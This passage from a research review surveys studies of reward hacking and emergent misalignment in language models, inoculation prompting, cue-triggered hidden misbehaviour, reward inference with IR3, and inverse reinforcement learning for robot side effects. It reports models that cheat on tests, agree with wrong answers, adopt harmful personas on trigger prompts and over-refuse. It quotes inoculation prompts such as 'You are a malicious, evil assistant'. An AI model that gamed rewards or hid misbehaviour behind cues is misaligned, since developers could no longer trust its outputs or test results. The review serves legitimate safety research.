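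Azarbal and colleagues therefore trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with. In every model, deleting the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. The effect is therefore not purely subliminal, but subliminal learning could help explain why it was strongest in GPT-4o-mini. Training a model on the answers without the reasoning would have separated the two explanations more cleanly, but the researchers didn't do this. They found the effect in only one programming task and a multiple-choice version of it.

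### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting is based on the idea that if deleting a request for cheating makes a model cheat more, adding one might make it cheat less. The developer leaves the bad answers in the training data but adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to each prompt, then removes the instruction when people use the model. Tan and colleagues proposed the method at the same time as Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in separate papers that are both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

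Tan and colleagues explain this by how surprising the answers are to the model. Suppose a model gives a cheating program a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary prompt. Its loss on that example is 4.6, so training strongly favours making cheating more likely. If an instruction to cheat raises the probability to 0.5, the loss is only 0.69. The instruction already accounts for most of the behaviour, so there is less pressure to change what the model does by default.

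Wichers and colleagues turn this into a rough formula. Let T be how strongly the model shows a trait, s the added instruction and T\* the level of the trait in the training answers. Then

T(after, without s) − T(before, without s) = k · (T\* − T(before, with s))

where k measures how much of the change carries over when the instruction is removed. Suppose every training answer cheats, the original model cheats 2 per cent of the time, and k is 1. An instruction that already makes the original model cheat 90 per cent of the time leaves only 10 points to learn, so the trained model cheats 12 per cent of the time without it. A weak instruction that gets 30 per cent leaves 70 points to learn, and the trained model ends up at 72 per cent.

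The formula also predicts when inoculation will remove something useful. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on answers that were both empathetic and playful, and added a request for playfulness to the training prompts. Playful answers also tend to be empathetic, so the model learned neither trait properly. When they wanted to teach playfulness and inoculated against brevity, the model learned nearly all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity.

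### How well inoculation works

In the main programming experiment, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on programs that all gamed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four inoculating instructions, the fine-tuned model wrote correct programs more often than the original model. The examples may still have taught it to write valid code and follow instructions. Adding unrelated instructions, such as a ban on C#, worked much worse, so a mismatch between training and test prompts doesn't explain the benefit.

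The method also reduced a model's reliance on a spurious feature in restaurant reviews, its agreement with users' wrong answers in arithmetic, and its rudeness in online arguments. Instructions that produced the bad behaviour more strongly beforehand tended to inoculate better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four comparisons. The formula doesn't predict the result of the programming experiment with Qwen-2-7B, where the instructions inoculated the model even though none of them had made the original model cheat.

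Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. Telling a model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced its later agreement with wrong solutions, but "respond as if" was much less effective. Developers also have to know which behaviour they want to prevent. Tan and colleagues added an instruction aimed at malice, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to examples of insecure code. This almost eliminated the broader misbehaviour, but the model still wrote insecure code.

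Khalifa and colleagues tried inoculation during reinforcement learning on their number puzzle. It reduced cheating to below 20 per cent but hurt honest performance early in training, and the model only partly recovered. If developers can identify the cheating examples, removing them looks better. Inoculation is more useful when developers can describe the problem but can't tell which examples have it.

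### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

An inoculated model has learned to associate the bad behaviour with a certain kind of prompt, so a similar prompt may bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, using prompts that instructed them to do so. The models behaved well without that instruction. With it, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6 per cent of the time if another model had written its training answers, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them itself.

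Innocent prompts can have the same effect. GPT-4.1 models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" instruction misbehaved when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Another experiment inoculated models against identifying as Hitler by training them with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. With no instruction at test time, most of the inoculated models almost never claimed to be Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31 per cent of the time. When given the training instruction, the inoculated models nearly always claimed to be Hitler, and some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A differently worded inoculation left far fewer triggers, so these results show only that such triggers can remain.

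Diluting bad examples with good ones hides the problem in a similar way. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them general questions, either plainly or with an instruction to format the answer as Python code. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

| Model | Plain questions, any mixture up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
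|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

As with the dashboard light in the driving experiments, the model's behaviour depends on a cue, here the format, that merely accompanied the bad examples. A tester who doesn't know what those examples looked like is unlikely to guess the right cue.

Including written reasoning in the training data reduced misaligned answers. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the training instruction fell to 3.1 per cent, from 18.4 per cent in an earlier version of the experiment. The reasoning typically explained that the user wanted a wrong answer, which gave the lie an innocent purpose. In Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the reasoning still referred to passing the tests after the researchers had deleted the instruction that prompted those references. Written reasoning can therefore make copying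 safer or more dangerous, depending on its content and whether the prompt still accounts for it.

Dubiński and colleagues think this may help explain why inoculation has worked better at Anthropic, where researchers reported that it cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in reinforcement learning. That training used the model's own answers and included its reasoning. But the tests did not include the inoculating instruction, so they could have missed misbehaviour that depends on it.

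### Teaching a model in advance that gaming is acceptable

Inoculation prompting requires developers to control the training prompts. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, asked whether developers could instead inoculate a model beforehand by changing what it believes about gaming. They generated about 56,000 documents, including invented magazine articles, that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in tests. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on these documents mixed with ordinary text, then used reinforcement learning to teach it specification gaming on programming tasks. The model therefore learned to game by maximising a reward, not by copying demonstrations.

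The documents appeared to work, in that the model described reward hacking favourably, defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating more than the original model did. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. On a combined score where higher is worse, its four training runs ended between 0.37 and 0.55, while five runs without the documents ended between 0.25 and 0.36. Ordinary inoculation prompting in the same tasks kept scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

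Part of the gap existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone made the model far more willing to use blackmail in one rather unrealistic test. Excluding that test, learning to cheat raised the score from 0.298 to 0.432 with the documents and from 0.265 to 0.298 without them. Most of the difference therefore still appeared during reinforcement learning.

Training on documents can influence what a model learns later. Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 19,000 documents linking reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, and models trained on them that then learned to cheat began to reason about ethical questions in terms of consequences. They suggest that such documents can create a new association but cannot easily override an old one, like the link between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and much more training on documents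 might have overridden the old association. Still, a model's stated opinion of gaming did not reliably predict how learning to game would change it.

### Inferring the reward from the trained model

Another approach is to let training finish and then work out what the model learned to pursue. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, apply inverse reinforcement learning to a language model trained on a reward, comparing it with the same model before that training. Training with a KL penalty makes high-reward answers exponentially more likely, so the change from the old model π₀ to the new model π reveals the reward. In units of the penalty's weight, it is

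R(x, y) = log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt x

An answer y that became much more common must have earned a high reward. To learn R, the researchers show a separate network one answer from the new model and four from the old one, and train it to pick out the new model's answer. It assigns answer i the probability

P(i) = exp(R(x, yᵢ)) / Σ exp(R(x, yⱼ))

where the sum runs over all five answers. The method needs samples from both models but no access to the original reward.

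Next, the researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each answer using a few features from a large learned dictionary, to split the inferred reward into the amount each feature adds. They then compare these amounts between ordinary answers and 100 to 500 known examples of gaming. Suppose a feature for padding adds 0.2 points on average to ordinary answers, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but 0.5 points to the gaming examples. That is three standard deviations above the ordinary average, and the threshold is two, so the method flags the feature. It would not flag a feature for helpfulness that adds a lot to both kinds of answer.

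Beigi and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B models trained with five known rewards. The inferred rewards ranked answers much as the true ones did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. They then used four methods to retrain models that had learned to game their reward. The first two columns below come from an experiment that used a second reward to represent what the designers wanted, and the last column comes from an experiment on a model that had become too cautious.

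| Retraining method | Wanted reward | Excess of the trained reward over the wanted one | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% |
| Ignore the flagged features | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Subtract points for them | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Limit their average contribution | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% |
| Copy the model's own cleanest answers | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% |

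The last method is a form of cloning and avoids further reinforcement learning. All four did better than the KL penalty, probably because they target particular features, whereas the penalty discourages every change.

The method is seriously limited because it needs known examples of gaming, so a developer must already have noticed the problem. The gaming in these tests was also fairly visible, such as padding and needless refusals. A feature that appears only with a rare cue might contribute almost nothing to the sampled answers, so the method could miss the kind of hidden misbehaviour that Dubiński and colleagues found. Beigi and colleagues also did not apply the method to a model that had learned gaming from demonstrations.

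### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

As with language models, selecting robot demonstrations by a test that a policy can game keeps the gaming in the data, and later reinforcement learning on that test may amplify it. Khalifa and colleagues' results suggest that developers should check a robot policy again after such training, even if the cloned policy rarely did harm.

Emergent misalignment is less likely to carry over to robot policies because it seems to depend on associations in human writing between cheating and other bad conduct. A policy trained only on camera images and arm movements has no such associations, so copying a demonstrator who knocks over bottles should make it clumsy with bottles and perhaps other objects, but not deceitful. This is less certain for vision-language-action models, which developers usually build from models trained on text and which none of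 these studies tested.

Inoculation would also be harder. A developer could label careless recordings with an instruction to be careless. But the method works best when the instruction already produces the behaviour, and safety instructions did not help the robot policies in *SafeStage*. The "good" and "bad" labels that Fan and colleagues tried without success resemble inoculation, though their policy had learned from both kinds of run and the labels did not describe the harm.

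## Can demonstrations reveal, even in principle, which effects are harmful?

No learner can extract information that the demonstrations don't contain. Suppose a demonstrator walks from one door to another in two steps, while a vase stands in a distant corner. A route through that corner would take six steps. Reaching the second door earns 10 points and each step loses 1. Later, somebody moves the vase onto the direct path, and walking around it takes four steps. The table shows each route's total points under three reward functions that differ only in the points they assign to breaking the vase.

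| Points for breaking the vase | Demonstrated room: direct route | Demonstrated room: through the vase | Changed room: through the vase | Changed room: round the vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| −100 | 8 | −96 | −92 | 6 |
| +3 | 8 | 7 | 11 | 6 |

In the demonstrated room, the direct route is best under all three rewards, so perfect demonstrations fit all three equally well, no matter how many there are. In the changed room, only an agent with the second reward avoids breaking the vase.

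Imperfect demonstrators reveal slightly more. Under the usual assumption that people choose better routes exponentially more often, someone indifferent to the vase would take the six-step route through it in about 1.8 per cent of walks. Observing a hundred direct walks therefore raises the odds that the demonstrator minds breaking the vase about sixfold. But if the vase were 20 extra steps away, an indifferent person would pass through it about once in 485 million walks. No realistic number of recordings could help, which is also why inference from the state of a room failed for the far-away vase.

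### Many rewards for one behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem, a policy π is optimal for a list of state rewards R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount on later rewards. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state, so the condition requires that no single change of action leads to a more valuable state on average. Because the condition is a set of inequalities, many different rewards can satisfy it. A reward of zero everywhere always does, since it makes every behaviour optimal.

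Amin and Singh separate two kinds of ambiguity in inferring rewards from behavior. In the less serious kind, the possible rewards differ only in their units, as when every reward is doubled or has the same number added to it. The more serious kind comes from watching the person in too few environments. In their example, someone in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is valuable, or perhaps square y, which lies on the way, has some value too. An experimenter can find out by adding walls. If the person goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, y must have some value. The equivalent experiment for the vase is to put it on the direct path and see whether the person avoids it.

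An experimenter who could rearrange the world at will could learn how much a person values each of 1,000 states, to an accuracy of 1 per cent, in about 27 experiments. The experimenter first offers the person choices between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. The experimenter then offers a choice between staying in each remaining state and a gamble between those two, adjusting the odds until the person has no preference. However, each experiment has to reveal what the person would do in every state, which is far more than one recorded demonstration shows.

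Amin and Singh also tested a more realistic experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The best single-maze method still misjudged some square by more than 5 points, but choosing further mazes to rule out as many rewards as possible was effective.

### A reward for smashing vases that nobody would notice

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly which rewards fit a demonstrator who chooses better actions exponentially more often. Even if the learner knows the probability of every action in every state, the reward could be

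f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

for any function v at all. Here λ measures how random the demonstrator's choices are, the sum runs over next states s′, and v(s) turns out to be the long-run value of state s. The nine-cell room with a vase has 17 states and four moves, so its reward consists of 68 numbers. The policy supplies three independent probabilities per state, or 51 numbers, which leaves 17 free.

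Because of this freedom, a reward can fit the demonstrations and still lead another agent to cause harm. Suppose we take any reward that fits and lower v by 100 in every state where the vase is broken. With a discount of 0.99, the new reward adds 99 points for breaking the vase and subtracts 1 point at every later step. The discounted deductions total 99 points, so the demonstrator would behave exactly the same. But for an agent with a discount of 0.9, they total only 9 points, so it gains 90 points by breaking the vase. In a home where somebody replaces broken vases, the agent could collect the 99 points repeatedly.

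In the same example, a second, less patient demonstrator who also leaves vases alone would rule out the altered reward, because that reward would lead them to smash the vases. Cao and colleagues prove that two demonstrators with the same reward determine it up to a constant if they have different discounts or act in sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends this analysis to three demonstrators.

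The remaining constant makes no difference in a task that never ends, but it can matter when an agent is able to end its run early. Kostrikov and colleagues found this with agents that learned to prolong or cut short their runs.

The theorem also relies on exact probabilities, including those of rare mistakes. If λ is 1, a demonstrator chooses an action that is 10 points worse than the best one about once in 22,000 choices. A thousand choices that leave a vase intact therefore show only that breaking it is worse by roughly 7 points or more, which isn't enough to distinguish a cheap ornament from an heirloom. Cao and colleagues add that small errors in the estimated probabilities can become large errors in the reward when the two environments are too similar, and that observations provide no information about the reward in states the demonstrator cannot reach.

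### Separating values from mistakes

These results assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward R and a planner p, which stands for everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including biases and errors. The learner sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

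They begin by observing that any reward fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Suppose someone nearly always walks round a vase. The following explanations all predict this equally well, but would lead a robot to do very different things.

| Supposed reward | Supposed planner | What a robot maximising the reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the vase is bad | Plans well, with some mistakes | Protect the vase |
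| Breaking the vase is good | Plans equally well for the opposite goal | Break the vase |
| Nothing matters | Acts from fixed habit | Anything |
| 1 point for doing whatever this person does | Takes the largest immediate reward | Copy the person, including the mistakes |

More observations don't help, because each planner can be defined to fit behaviour in every environment. Without further assumptions, any policy the robot follows could, under some reward, lose at least half of the largest loss possible across all policies and rewards.

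Preferring the simpler explanation fails here, although scientists usually choose that way between explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. An explanation's planner and reward together determine the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The last two explanations in the table add only a few lines to that description, so they are close to the simplest possible. The second is about as simple as the first, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs.

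The final step, which Armstrong and Mindermann state as a conjecture, is that the true explanation is probably more complicated than the trivial ones. It has to include details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. The earlier steps depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character.

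One reply is that we can add assumptions about the demonstrator. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that minimal assumptions about planners and rewards, together with enough data, will be sufficient to infer the reward. People routinely judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share such assumptions. Assuming that people pursue their goals more often than they work against them rules out the explanation that a demonstrator consistently does the opposite of what they want, and assuming that people respond to rewards at all rules out the explanation that the demonstrator's behaviour is unrelated to any reward.

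This reply answers the claim that inference is hopeless, but a slightly wrong assumption can still do damage. Suppose a person assigns a penalty of 10 points to breaking a vase, but breaks one in every ten runs when steering a robot because the camera doesn't show the robot's elbow. Going straight saves 2 points. A learner that treats every mistake as a noisy choice infers a penalty of only 4.2 points, since that predicts breakage in a tenth of runs, and its robot will then break a vase to save 5 points.

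A perfect theory of human error would not solve the problem in the first table either. That demonstrator made no mistakes, and this fact was already built into the learner. The learner lacked an assumption about the reward itself, for example that people usually dislike having their belongings broken.

### When the demonstrator sees more than the learner

Copying a demonstrator requires no theory of what people value, but it does require observing what the demonstrator responded to. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a learner that studies drone footage of motorway traffic. A driver slows down when the tail light of the car in front comes on, but the footage doesn't show the light.

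In a simplified model of driving, the car in front slows down half the time. The driver always responds correctly and earns a reward of α. The clone doesn't see everything the driver sees and learns only that drivers accelerate half the time, so it accelerates at random and earns 0.5α. More footage makes its estimate of that frequency more precise but doesn't improve its driving. The error bounds for cloning don't cover this case, because they assume that the policy and the demonstrator see the same state.

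Imitation is still possible if the learner's inputs account for every hidden influence on both the demonstrator's action and the outcome. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) considers a driver who reacts to car horns, which a visual dataset does not record. If the horns depend only on traffic visible in the footage, the learner can infer when they sound. A clone can also match the demonstrator despite a bad early action if later actions cancel its effect on the outcome. Bareinboim and colleagues explain that if neither condition holds for some action, there can be an environment with the same causal structure in which every clone performs worse than the demonstrator.

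The conditions were tested on 10,000 randomly generated models for each of four causal structures. Imitation was impossible in one structure. In the other three, the performance of a clone whose inputs met the conditions differed from the demonstrator's by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 per cent. For a clone given every available input, the average gap was 0.05 to 0.26 per cent, so extra information sometimes made imitation worse. These average gaps are small, and much smaller than the halving of reward in the tail-light example.

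With side effects, the hidden influence may be an object's value. Suppose a demonstrator knows that one of two identical-looking vases is an heirloom, so he takes care around it but brushes past the other. A clone whose only input is the vases' appearance will take care around each about half the time.

Bareinboim and colleagues also show how much a little knowledge of the reward can help. In a version without the hidden light, the driver makes an error in 10 per cent of cases and earns 0.9α, and the clone copies the errors. A learner given only the fact that α is positive can choose the right action every time and earn α. If α were negative, the same policy would be the worst possible one. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner can't infer the sign of the reward from behaviour and simplicity.

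### What questions can add

A person can supply the missing information directly. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that, by default, may change only what its user has explicitly permitted. In the paper's example, the user asks the robot to turn off a switch in a building with doors, boxes and a carpet. The robot finds the best plan that changes nothing without permission, then asks whether it may change the features whose change would help most.

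The robot picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the most reward it could lose by not having asked a better one. Suppose it needs 12 steps if it changes nothing, 6 if it may cross the carpet and 4 if it may move a box, and it can ask about only the carpet or the box. It should ask about the box, because if the answer is no, it misses at most the 6 steps that crossing the carpet would have saved. If it asked about the carpet and the answer was no, it could miss the 8 steps that moving the box would have saved.

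Zhang, Durfee and Singh found that their algorithm was faster than a more exhaustive search and chose better questions than the best known heuristic. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), by the same researchers, addresses cases where every route requires a change that nobody has permitted. The goal is to ask the fewest questions needed to find a safe plan or prove that none exists. In their experiments, a fast approximate method needed close to the minimum number of questions.

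Anand and Saisubramanian's robot, which also chooses the form of its questions, starts by assuming that all its actions are harmless and revises this as people answer. It can therefore break a vase that it hasn't asked about. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's robot has the opposite default, so it won't harm an object it hasn't asked about, but it can get stuck until someone answers.

Each question uses part of a fixed budget, and the robot allows for the chance that the person won't answer in the requested format. In every batch, it asks about at least one situation from each group of similar ones. The vase world needs only three groups (no vase, a vase on carpet and a vase on a hard floor), so the robot can apply a few answers to the whole grid. A real home would be harder, because 20 yes-or-no features can combine in more than a million ways.

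As in the vase world, the average cost of reaching the goal rose from 36 to 49 in a simulated city, where the robot learned to avoid damaging grass, and from 40 to 46 in a box-pushing task. In the Atari game Freeway, the average cost fell from 61,661 to 1,727 because every collision with a car had been knocking the player back.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2020) presents a method that generates imaginary behaviour and asks the user "what if?" questions about it, so a person could object to breaking a vase before any robot had broken one. This makes up for the shortage of accidents in careful demonstrations, provided that the system can generate the relevant accident.

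### Language models as a source of answers

People will answer only so many questions, so it would help if a language model could answer some for them. Its training text includes information that recordings of behaviour lack, such as complaints about broken belongings and opinions about other people's mistakes. The text also covers objects that no demonstrator went near. Learning from it requires assuming that people mostly mean what they write, but this is a modest assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary.

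Recent evidence is encouraging but indirect. Ratings from other models helped reduce harm in *ShieldVLA* and in Overman and Bayati's text games, but Kiemel and colleagues found that such ratings differed between models. None of these results shows that a model's ratings match those of the people whose belongings are at risk. Telling a robot policy which effects are harmful may not be enough either, since specific safety warnings did not help the policies in *SafeStage*.

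General knowledge is also not enough to settle questions on which people differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and other work in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational. A model may have learned that people usually value vases and discard empty boxes, but not that a particular box holds someone's letters.

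Even rough knowledge could reduce the number of questions, though. Suppose a robot gains 2 points by going straight through an object instead of round it, loses 100 if it damages something the owner values, and loses 1 for the owner's effort if it asks first. If a model estimates a 90 per cent chance that the owner minds about a vase, the robot should walk round it without asking, because permission would gain an average of only 0.2 points. If the chance is 20 per cent for an empty box, the robot should ask, because permission would gain an average of 1.6 points. Going straight through the box without asking would lose an average of 18. The robot should do that only if the estimated chance that the owner doesn't mind is above about 99 per cent and there is good evidence that the estimate is reliable.
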